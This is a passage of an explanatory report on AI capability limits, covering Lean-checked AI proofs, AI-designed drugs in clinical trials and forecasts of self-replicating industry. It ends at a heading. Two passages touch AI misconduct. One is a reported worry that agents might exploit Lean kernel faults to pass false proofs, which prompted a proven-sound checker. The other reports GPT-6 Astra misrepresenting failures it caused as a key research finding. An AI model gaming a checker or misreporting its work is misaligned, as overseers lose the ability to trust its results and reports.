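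Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. His attempt at a human-readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, 2026). Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true but cannot yet explain why, which makes the proof's ideas harder to use elsewhere.

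Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, about four hours apart. The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Both combine products that take one entry from every row and column, but the determinant subtracts half of the products, while the permanent adds them all. A 30-by-30 table has about 10<sup>32</sup> such products, but shortcuts give the determinant in tens of thousands of steps. The proofs establish that no comparable shortcut using only addition and multiplication exists for the permanent. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that this does not settle the better-known question of P versus NP, because ordinary computers can also manipulate individual bits.

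This work matters to the question of a capability limit because of how the AI reached its results. None of the results is a technology, and showing that a vortex can make an equation break down will not produce a better aircraft.

### Attempts, checks and stored progress

Suppose an agent has one chance in 10,000 of proving a theorem. If 10,000 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

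1 − (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 63%

The failed attempts may look just as convincing as the successful one. A reviewer who mistakenly approved 1% of them would accept about a hundred bad proofs along with the good one. Making many attempts therefore helps only if the check is very reliable and takes little computing time. One of the programs that checked the Riemann proof got through all 17 million lines in 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

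Checking also lets agents build on each other's work. The longest chain of dependent results in the Tsinghua project had 458 levels. If an agent got each level right 99% of the time and nobody checked, the whole chain would be correct only about 1% of the time. With a check at every level, the agent redoes the roughly 1% of levels that fail, so later levels rest only on results known to be correct. 韩 says the system also records failed approaches so that agents don't repeat them, and works out a result only once when several tasks need it. The system finished its four theorems in about seven months, while fifteen people had earlier spent six years on just one of them.

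The Navier–Stokes result fits this account less well. OpenAI says the Lean translation came after the agents had their solution, so the agents seem to have found it mainly by reasoning and exchanging messages. That is some evidence that AI can sustain a long argument without a computer confirming each step.

Lean checks each step of a proof with a small program called the kernel, which can have faults. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding these faults in 2026, and some people worried that an agent might exploit one instead of finding a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. In response, he created a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof. It was one of the programs that checked the Riemann proof.

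A proof checker cannot verify that the theorem in the code is the one people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives Fermat's Last Theorem as a simple example. The theorem is that a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version carelessly stated for natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would spot this at once. But the statement of Axiom's theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those for the 26 exceptional groups. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof works. If one group were defined wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false.

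Software developers can use much the same method. An agent can write a program, run thousands of tests on it in minutes and try again until it passes. Tests are weaker than proofs, since a program can pass them all and still fail on a case nobody thought of. Developers can prove some programs correct, as Breitner did, but they first have to define exactly what the program should do, which is feasible for a proof checker and much harder for, say, a hospital's booking system. Skill at mathematics also doesn't guarantee skill at software, or vice versa. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software.

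### Where the models fall short

Epoch AI has also tested six models on work with no automatic check. The models did tasks that Epoch's own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and people graded the results by the standard they would apply to an employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that no model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings.

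In an earlier round in October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then wrongly presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Both leading models scored 65% in that round. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that a score of 65% still means a failed task, because a person has to find and fix what is wrong. But the gap may not last long, since Anthropic's next model gained 17 points within weeks, and Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first try.

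### Fields without a proof checker

In most other fields, checking an idea requires a physical test. OpenAI could run 10,000 agents on an equation, but if AI proposed 10,000 treatments for a disease and one of them was good, a drug developer could not test them all. AI below superintelligence should therefore progress fastest in fields where simulations are accurate enough to replace most tests. In other fields, its progress will depend more on how well it ranks its ideas before anyone tests them.

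Epoch's results cast doubt on that ranking. Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. If developers used such a model instead of Lean to choose among thousands of attempts, it would often choose badly, and more attempts would give it more chances to be wrong.

In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, more than half of them without any Lean code. According to Xena, OpenAI had retracted three of those by mid-November because of a sign error. That is under 1%, though mathematicians had had only about five weeks to look for mistakes. If the true error rate is anywhere near that low, AI's unchecked reasoning is already fairly reliable in mathematics. It may be less reliable in subjects where developers cannot train models on problems with definite answers.

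### Whether 10,000 agents are a superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues define a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, and does so far faster. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, about a thousandth of that time. Nobody knows whether tens of thousands of mathematicians could have solved the problem in a decade, because so many have never worked on it together. But the agents quite possibly met this definition's standard on that problem.

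The agents did not meet the standard reliably. The same effort began with every open Millennium Prize Problem and solved one, although OpenAI moved agents off the others early. The AI Futures Project's definitions also cover virtually all cognitive tasks, and the best public models are still worse than an ordinary employee at planning an experiment. Adding copies may not fix poor judgement if every copy has the same weakness. The group is better described as superhuman in one field but not superintelligent overall.

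A limit set at TED-AI would have allowed all of these results. It would also allow much larger groups, since their size depends mainly on money. If the cost of a fixed amount of AI work keeps falling fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues expect when hardware and algorithms both improve, the $6.5 million Navier–Stokes search would cost about six dollars in ten years. A student could then afford one, even if no single model had become more capable.

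## Medicines and cures for disease

Developers have to test a medicine by giving it to people and waiting, whereas a computer can check a proof. Most medicines that reach human testing turn out to be unsafe or ineffective. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) cites an estimate that developing a new drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion.

Drug development starts with a target, usually a protein that seems to cause a disease or make it worse. Chemists look for a molecule that changes how the protein behaves, then modify it until it is strong enough, reaches the right part of the body and stays there long enough. They test versions in cells and animals to see whether the molecule has the intended effect and what dose is poisonous. The best version becomes the candidate for human trials. Phase I looks for a safe dose, often in healthy volunteers.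 Phase II gives a first indication of whether the drug helps patients, and Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. If the results are good, the company applies for approval from a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

The table below uses the FDA's figures for the size and length of trials, as listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The success rates are for 2014 to 2023 and come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*. The time needed to find a drug candidate comes from Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI.

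| Stage | People | Usual time | Share that succeed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Finding a candidate | none | 2.5 to 4 years | no comparable figure |
| Phase I | 20 to 100 | several months | 47% |
| Phase II | up to several hundred | several months to 2 years | 28% |
| Phase III | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 55% |
| Regulator's decision | none | about 6 months with priority | 92% |

The four success rates multiply to 6.7%, so about one drug in 15 that enters human trials reaches the market. Three years earlier the figure was 7.9%, according to In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, which draws on the same database of nearly 11,000 programmes. The odds also depend on the disease. MedPath gives 19.1% for blood disorders, 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for lung and airway diseases.

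Even at the slow end of the FDA's ranges, the three phases add up to less than seven years. But the whole clinical stage took 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 the year before, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Its author, Brian O'Dwyer, is an executive at IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies. Waiting probably accounts for much of the difference. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that recruiting enough patients for a trial took 16.3 months, and that the gaps between one trial and the next grew by three months.

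### Targets and molecules

AI has made the most progress at the start of drug development. AlphaFold 3, a newer version of the protein-structure program, also predicts how a small molecule attaches to a protein, which lets chemists see where a possible drug would fit. IsoDDE, a system from Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of the AlphaFold work, estimates how tightly the molecule would hold on, so chemists can make and test only the most promising ones (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach*, 2026).

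In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of whether such predictions carry over to unfamiliar structures. When the company raised $5 billion in November, it reported good results from laboratory work on cancer and immune diseases but was still preparing its first drugs for human trials (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). It was founded in 2021, and after five years with some of the best prediction software in the world, it does not yet have evidence from patients.

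Insilico used AI to choose the target as well. Its drug rentosertib is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. Patients typically survive two to four years after diagnosis, and existing drugs slow the scarring but do not reverse it. Insilico's software combined measurements from scarred tissue with scientific papers, patents and what biologists know about ageing. It ranked a protein called TNIK as the best target in its class. A lead investigator on the drug's trials says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. A second AI system then generated molecules to block TNIK.

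*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor*, the research article on this work, reports that it took roughly 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a candidate. Insilico's other programmes have averaged 12 to 18 months, and its chemists made only 60 to 200 molecules for each. The company chose the industry average it compares itself with, and a quickly chosen candidate is not necessarily a good one. But it has repeated the result 31 times, and 13 of those candidates have been cleared for human trials, so the saving of a year or two looks real.

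AI has also started to do some of the laboratory work. Insilico used an AI-driven automated laboratory to study the protein TNIK in ageing cells, and found that blocking it reduced some of the harmful substances these cells release. Cell experiments like this give results in days or weeks, so they suit an AI that learns by trial and error much better than human trials do.

Results in cells and animals are poor predictors of how well a drug will work in patients. According to the abstract of *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, earlier targets for this lung disease did not lead to effective treatments. Rentosertib reduced scarring in several organs in animals, but an AI that optimises drugs for success in animals may get better at treating animals without getting better at treating people.

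### AI-designed drugs in human trials

As of November 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug discovered or designed by AI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, an immune disease that causes scaly patches on the skin. The biotechnology company Nimbus discovered it, and the Japanese drug company Takeda now owns it. In two Phase III trials, 69% to 71% of patients taking zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% of those on placebo. Between 25% and 33% of patients taking the drug had completely clear skin, according to BioSpace. The FDA should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

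People disagree about whether AI deserves the credit. Nimbus used physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but biologists already knew the target. Nimbus's head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so the drug will have spent about seven years in testing and review even though it works very well.

Rentosertib is a better test because both its target and its molecule came from AI. In Phase I, 78 healthy people took the drug. Insilico then ran a small Phase II trial, in which 71 patients in China received one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, along with their usual medicines. The trial was mainly meant to check safety, and side effects were about equally common in all four groups. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver damage, diarrhoea and low potassium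 as rare side effects.

The trial also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. This rose by 98.4 mL in patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in those on placebo, which is encouraging for a disease that normally only gets worse. But each group had about 18 people, and AJMC gives the 95% confidence interval for the placebo group as a fall of 116.1 mL to a rise of 75.6 mL, so the trial barely established what happens to patients without the drug. The 60 mg group also had the best result of the three treatment groups, and the best of several small groups tends to look better than it really is.

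Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico Medicine skipped the larger Phase II trial that would usually come next and went directly to Phase III in China. Insilico announced the first dose in September 2026. The trial will treat 320 patients at 47 hospitals and clinics for 52 weeks and measure how fast their breathing declines, according to Respiratory Therapy. The main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry. That is 37 months after the announcement, although each patient is treated for only 12 months, and it is twice as long as the AI took to get from a target to a drug candidate.

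A typical drug that starts Phase III has about a 51% chance of approval (0.55 × 0.92). Rentosertib's chance is probably somewhat lower, because it skipped a trial that many drugs fail.

Generate Biomedicines used AI to optimise an antibody for severe asthma. It is testing the antibody in two Phase III trials of 786 people each and expects results around the end of 2028. Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but Bilodeau reports that the drug never got past an early trial.

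Individual cases like these cannot show whether AI makes drugs more likely to succeed in trials. *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs* (Roland, 2026) compared small companies' programmes that had verifiably used AI with those of similar companies that had not. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI programmes succeeded in Phase I, a substantially higher rate than for the other programmes. In Phase II, the AI programmes did no better than the others. Too few had finished Phase III to compare.

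This pattern makes sense because most of the companies used AI to design a molecule for a target that biologists already knew. A well-designed molecule is less likely to have unexpected toxic effects, which helps in Phase I. But a drug that works as intended can still fail in Phase II if its target turns out not to matter much in the human disease. The Phase I advantage may not be entirely due to AI. If other companies have already tried drugs against the same target, a new one is less likely to be unexpectedly toxic, whoever designs it. Roland also cautions that the sample is small.

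The drugs in these trials came from older AI. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, before chatbots were in common use, and rentosertib came from specialised software rather than from agents like those that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. If a current model designed an excellent drug tomorrow, Phase III results might not arrive until the mid-2030s. The lack of an approved AI drug is therefore weak evidence about what AI at the level of top experts could do, though it is good evidence about how long it would take to find out.

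### Time saved and failures avoided

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop: three to find a candidate, one for further safety tests in animals, seven for human trials and one for regulatory review. If AI cuts the first step from three years to one and changes nothing else, development takes 10 years, which is 1.2 times as fast. Even if AI found the candidate instantly, development would still take nine years.

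If AI also halved the failure rate at every stage of testing and approval, the success rate would rise from 47% to 73.5% in Phase I, from 28% to 64% in Phase II, from 55% to 77.5% in Phase III and from 92% to 96% at regulatory review. The chance of passing all four stages would then be 35%.

| What AI changes | Years per drug | Approvals per 100 drugs entering trials |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 12 | 6.7 |
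| Finds candidates faster | 10 | 6.7 |
| The same, and halves failures in Phase I | 10 | 10.4 |
| The same, but halves failures in Phase II instead | 10 | 15.2 |
| The same, and halves failures at every stage | 10 | 35.0 |

Halving the failures in trials would help far more than speeding up discovery. Faster discovery would bring each drug forward by two years, but after that the same number would arrive each year as before. Halving the failures would produce five times as many drugs from the same trials. If a disease has five candidate drugs in trials, the chance that at least one succeeds would rise from 29% to 88%, assuming the candidates' chances are independent.

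Faster discovery could also increase the number of drugs, since a team that needs a third of the time can produce three times as many candidates. But someone would have to fund three times as many trials and find patients for them, and 14 in 15 candidates would still fail.

So far, the evidence from human trials puts AI closest to the third row of the table. Going further requires choosing better targets, which is the strongest case for more intelligent AI. Here it is also possible to estimate how much progress a capability limit might prevent. If AI below the limit raised the success rate to 35%, a superintelligence that never picked a bad drug could multiply that rate by at most 2.9. If AI below the limit improved only Phase I, the maximum further gain would be nearly tenfold.

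Some large time savings don't require AI. According to *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials*, Phase II and Phase III usually take 6.7 years when run one after the other, while a combined trial takes 37 months. Combining them would save about 3.6 years, which is more than the time needed to find a candidate in the example. The figure comes from an ALS trial that followed about 160 patients per drug for six months, so it would not apply to diseases that progress slowly. But it suggests that a good part of the delay comes from how people organise trials.

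The chief executive of Novartis, one of the largest drug companies, expects AI to cut development from 12 years to eight within a decade, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Health & biomed*. Finding a candidate takes only three or four of those years, so he must be counting on savings in the trials too. AI could plausibly save some time there by identifying suitable patients, preparing applications and planning the next trial before the last one ends. O'Dwyer thinks AI may turn out to be most valuable here.

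### A century of biology in ten years

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicts in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

Amodei's five to ten years start when developers have what he calls powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can work by itself for days or weeks and direct experiments through people or robots. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. The quality of its thinking would be about equal to that of the best human experts or somewhat better, so it is much closer to TED-AI than to superintelligence as the AI Futures Project defines it. If Amodei is right, a limit set just above TED-AI would still allow most of the medical progress people hope for from superintelligence.

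Amodei argues that fairly few discoveries drive most progress in biology. Many of them are new methods of measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that talent matters a lot. Some also came much later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial DNA sequences that led to CRISPR, but took about 25 years to realise they could use the system to edit genes. With millions of excellent researchers looking for such opportunities, Amodei thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often.

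He does not think intelligence is enough by itself. He lists five things that limit what it can achieve:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace
- missing data
- systems too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict
- laws, habits and other constraints that people impose
- the laws of physics

He thinks these limits will slow progress most at first and less later, because an intelligent system will find ways around many of them. It might invent a faster experiment, or a laboratory model that better predicts what a drug will do in humans. But he expects some delay to remain however intelligent the AI is, so he predicts a tenfold acceleration rather than a hundredfold one.

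Clinical trials are the obvious difficulty, and Amodei has an interesting answer. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so that it takes many patients to tell whether they do anything. Statistics supports him on this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups, a trial needs about

n = 16 × (σ/d)²

patients in each group, where σ is the typical variation between patients. If σ is 200 mL of lung capacity and the drug adds 50 mL, each group needs 256 patients. If the drug adds 200 mL, 16 are enough. A drug that works four times as well needs a sixteenth of the patients.

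But trials also have to show that a drug is safe, and a larger benefit does not make rare side effects easier to find. About 70% of patients taking the psoriasis drug zasocitinib got clear or almost clear skin, against 12% on placebo, so a few dozen people would have been enough to prove that it works. Takeda's Phase III evidence covers nearly 3,000, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). That is about the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. Regulators might accept more uncertainty about a drug that cures a fatal cancer, but they would be unlikely to accept it for a drug that treats a skin disease.

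Amodei also points to the Covid vaccines, which regulators authorised within about a year. Their high effectiveness was only one reason for the speed. The virus was spreading so fast that researchers needed only a few months to see whether the vaccines worked, tens of thousands of people volunteered for trials, and governments paid for factories before the results were in. Few of these conditions apply to Alzheimer's disease.

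A harder problem for the prediction is that researchers learn from each round of human trials before they start the next. In the 12-year example, if the first two phases and the gap between them take four years, it takes about eight years to find a candidate, test it in animals and get it through Phase II. About 12 such rounds fit in a century. Even if AI cut the search for a candidate to one year, each round would take six years, and fewer than two would fit in ten years. To make a century of progress in that time, researchers would have to do most of their learning outside human trials, in cells, animals, artificial tissues or simulations that predict human results much better than today's do. Amodei expects AI to build such models. Whether it can is probably the most important question about AI and medicine, and there is no good evidence yet that it can, because AI programmes have not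 done better in Phase II.

Luuk, the Pfizer researcher whose simulations showed that slow tests hold back even an ideal experimenter, would expect much less than Amodei. In *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico says it cut the search for a drug candidate to 13 months, but adds that this does not matter unless the drugs prove safe and effective in Phase I to III trials.

O'Dwyer goes further and writes that scientific ability and access to technology are no longer the main obstacles to productivity. He blames slow decisions, badly coordinated trials and overworked hospital staff. He is right that these cause delays, but his employer is paid to run trials, and his diagnosis doesn't fit the failure rates very well. If 72% of drugs fail in Phase II, better organisation would mostly help companies identify those failures sooner.

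Missing data may be a bigger obstacle. There is no dataset on drugs' effects in the human body comparable to the measurements AlphaFold learned from, and drug companies keep many of their results private. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all been asking biotechnology companies for such data, and Anthropic opened its own biology laboratory in San Francisco in the spring of 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. This suggests that the developers of the most capable models don't expect reasoning alone to be enough. A superintelligence would need data too, although it might need less.

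Incentives are also a problem. Known targets are a safer investment than new ones, and Roland found that they account for the largest share of AI programmes. Most of the AI deals that drug companies signed in 2025 were for discovery, where AI saves a couple of years at most, rather than for trials, which take up most of the development time. More intelligent AI would not by itself change either habit. Governments could address both, for instance by paying for trials of drugs with new targets or requiring companies to share the results of failed trials.

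Amodei's prediction is therefore more plausible for knowledge than for treatments. AI at about the level of top experts might well find most of the century's important biological mechanisms within ten years. Many of the resulting medicines would still be in trials then, and a smarter AI would have to wait for the trials too.

### Curing diseases and halting ageing

Amodei expects powerful AI to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer and perhaps double the human lifespan to about 150 years. Doubling lifespan would take more than curing diseases one at a time, because a person cured of one age-related disease goes on ageing and soon becomes likely to get another.

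In adults, the yearly risk of death roughly doubles every eight years. Curing a disease that causes a quarter of deaths at every age would cut that risk by 25%, which would delay each level of risk by 8 × log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.75), or about 3.3 years. Cures that removed 90% of all deaths at every age would delay it by about 27 years, but people would still grow frail. If a treatment instead slowed ageing so that the risk doubled every 16 years, someone who started it at 40 would not reach the risk that an 80-year-old faces today until 120.

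To confirm directly that a treatment extends human life, researchers would have to follow people for 80 years. Drugs already extend the lives of rats considerably, but those experiments finish quickly because a rat lives only about three years. Amodei therefore says that researchers need reliable measurements that quickly show whether a treatment is slowing human ageing.

The leading candidates are ageing clocks, which are statistical models that estimate a person's biological age from measurements such as the proteins in their blood. In September, Insilico Medicine's *英矽智能AI创新药Rentosertib展现抗衰潜力* (2026) announced that six such clocks had shifted towards younger ages during rentosertib's 12-week trial. Griffin (2026), in the doctor's newsletter *The Arising*, still regards breathing and safety as the decisive tests for the drug. That seems right, because the patients had a lung disease that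 involves inflammation and scarring, and a drug that reduces both could change the measurements without slowing ageing elsewhere in the body. Insilico itself acknowledged in July, when it had results only from cells, that those results did not establish rentosertib as an anti-ageing treatment.

AI short of superintelligence could build better clocks than these. But a clock is useful only if a drug that slows it also makes people live longer, and researchers can learn that only by treating people and waiting to see how long they live. If they started with 80-year-olds, a large effect on death rates would show within a few years. Finding out whether a treatment that starts at 40 could keep someone healthy to 120 would take far longer, no matter which AI designed the treatment.

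## Cheap energy and factories that build factories

Companies already know how to build power stations, steel mills and machine tools, and it doesn't take decades to find out whether a power station works. But every extra factory has to be run by people, the only input that factories can't produce.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues that human-level AI would remove this limit. He reasons that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, and factories can make robots. Industry would then produce its own workers and the power plants to run them. Even assuming no other new technology and no superintelligence, he finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, instead of once every few decades.

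Robots would pay for themselves quickly. One that costs $30,000 and does work that would otherwise cost $30 an hour would earn back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work. Today, people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories now would be pointless because there aren't enough workers to staff them. With robot workers, owners could put most of the output into further growth.

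### How fast industry can copy itself

Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) gives a quick estimate of how fast factories could double their buildings and machines. In 2022, American manufacturers produced about half as much value as their buildings and machines were worth. If all of that output had been new buildings and machines, they would have doubled their stock in about two years. Factories that ran day and night under skilled AI management might do it in a year or less.

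This method counts a dollar of any output as a dollar of whatever the next factory needs, even though biscuits, for example, can't be used to build a steel mill. Binder's more careful method uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, he allows for poorer ores, a switch away from fossil fuels, and average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. The economy would then double in 1.2 years if factories ran as hard as they could in a national emergency, and in nine months if they never stopped. If people consumed part of the output, the doubling times would rise to about 2.2 and 1.2 years.

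Growth would start more slowly, because today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but few of the machines that make machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the transition on the assumption that no one's living standards fall. If half of all output goes into investment and new plants take half a year to build, energy production takes 4.3 years to double the first time and 2.3 years the second. In a version without construction delays, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

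### A power system that repays its energy in days

These figures assume the production methods of 2017. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, which Denain and Ho called the only study of its kind, examines how much faster energy production could grow with better technology. Binder chose energy because the power industry takes longest to replace its own capital. In an all-electric economy with today's solar farms, that would take about 1.6 years, compared with a month for makers of machine tools.

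The calculation uses the energy payback time, which is how long a system takes to produce the energy needed to build it. A panel that takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day has a payback time of ten days. If all the panels' output went into making more panels, their number would double in about 0.69 times the payback time, or seven days.

Most of the material in an ordinary solar panel is there to make it last 25 years outdoors. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel needs to last only long enough to help build its successors, so Binder designs his to last one year. It is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, much like the sheeting farmers lay over soil. Robots would unroll it on the ground and pin it down with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light very strongly. Each layer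 is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. At a sunny site, a square metre would deliver about 40 watts averaged over day and night, and would take little more than a day to generate as much energy as was used to make it (4.1 MJ).

The rest of the system takes more energy to build than the panels do. The table shows a version with batteries for the night and a 1,000 km power line, made with today's industrial processes. A watt of output delivers 0.0864 MJ a day, the figure used to convert the second column into the third.

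| Part of the system | Energy to build it, per watt delivered | Payback time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Panels | 0.15 MJ | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and power line | 0.57 MJ | 6.6 days |
| Batteries | 0.17 MJ | 2.0 days |
| Whole system | 0.90 MJ | 10.4 days |

Based on energy alone, this system could double in about seven days. Including the energy needed to build the smelters, factories and vehicles raises that to 13 days, and delays in processing materials and building the factories raise it to 16. Binder's other versions, with and without batteries and the long power line, take nine to 23 days to double.

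If output doubles every T days, it grows in a year by a factor of

2<sup>365/T</sup>

For T = 16, that is about seven million. No power system could grow that much on Earth. The world uses about 18 terawatts (TW), and covering all of its land with Binder's panels would supply about 6,000 TW. That is 333 times current use, or 8.4 doublings, which would take four and a half months. The short doubling time therefore suggests that energy need not hold back the rest of industry, even though such growth could not last a year.

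Other industries would limit how much cheap energy could speed up growth, though. Binder tested what would happen if energy cost nothing and other industries kept their present methods. The shortest doubling time for the whole economy fell only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel became the limit. He thinks robots, vehicles and computer chips could be even harder to speed up because they have long supply chains.

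The estimate for the factories is also less solid than the one for the panels. Binder had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, work out the lightest plant that could carry out each of 36 processes and last a year. Most of the important ones were up to six times lighter than today's equivalents, which seems achievable, but the transport fleet was 19 times lighter.

Delays matter more the faster the system grows, because materials that sit in an unfinished plant could have been producing power elsewhere. If P is the payback time and L the average delay before a new part starts working, the fastest possible growth rate g satisfies

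g × P × e<sup>gL</sup> = 1

Not counting the factories, Binder's payback time of 10.4 days and a delay of 2.4 days before new equipment starts working mean the system doubles in about nine days. If that delay were half a year, doubling would take two months. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* finds the same pattern across the economy, with more efficient machines hardly helping once delays are as long as the doubling time. AI would have to shorten the delays by building faster and keeping factories close together.

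### Comparing the forecasts

MacAskill and Moorhouse, who expect a century of technological progress in a decade, call the growth of self-copying industry an "industrial explosion". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a fairly modest example, in which automated factories take two years to build copies of themselves and devote three-quarters of their capacity to doing so, so their number doubles about every two and a half years. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think peak growth could be far faster, with doubling times of days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their total weight in less than a week. The flies show that physics allows a machine with a brain and moving parts to copy itself that fast, but not that anything able to make steel and computer chips could.

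Growth might also accelerate as people and AI learn to make robots more cheaply. Forethought estimates that the number of robots would have to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take six months each, so after four and a half years there would be 64 times as many robots and the next doubling would take three months. If this pattern continued, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, so physical limits would have to stop it before then.

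The AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 also involves very fast growth. The organization recommends the plan's policies and predicts their effects. In its scenario, output grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33. Countries then use tradable limits on computing power to hold growth to one doubling a year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work.

Many economists expect much slower growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10% a year "extremely unlikely" within 10 to 15 years and consider 4% to 5% more reasonable, even though they say an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening.

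| Forecast | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Moll and Imas, at 4.5% a year | 16 years | 1.045-fold | 1.6-fold |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse's worked example | 2.5 years | 1.3-fold | 16-fold |
| Binder, 2017 methods, everything reinvested | 1.2 years | 1.8-fold | 320-fold |
| Plan A in 2032–33 | 1.1 years | 1.85-fold | 470-fold |
| Plan A's cap on growth | 1 year | 2-fold | 1,024-fold |

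The ten-year figures simply extend each rate, which none of the forecasters necessarily expects to last that long.

The forecasts differ partly because Moll and Imas measure GDP, which values goods at their prices, while Binder measures physical output. If steel and electricity became very cheap, their production could soar while GDP rose much less. Moll and Imas also count from today, whereas Binder counts from the day when AI and robots can do every job that production requires. Someone could accept both forecasts if that day is more than a decade away.

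Jones and Tonetti give a reason to think it might be. In their model, tasks that still depend on slowly improving human labour limit output even after machines have taken over most of the others. Their draft is preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate how fast automation advances. Binder replies that displaced workers could move to the remaining tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold, or more than four doublings, before it ran out of workers. That works for tasks most people can learn, but less well for a task like commissioning a chip factory, which few people know how to do.

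Plan A's growth rate is close to Binder's, but Plan A reaches it earlier than his estimates suggest. He estimates that energy production would take about four years after full automation to double for the first time, an average of 19% a year. Plan A has growth of 85% by 2032–33, even though it doesn't pause at TED-AI until the mid-2030s. Software and other services might grow that fast by then, but power stations and steel mills probably could not.

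### What slows building now

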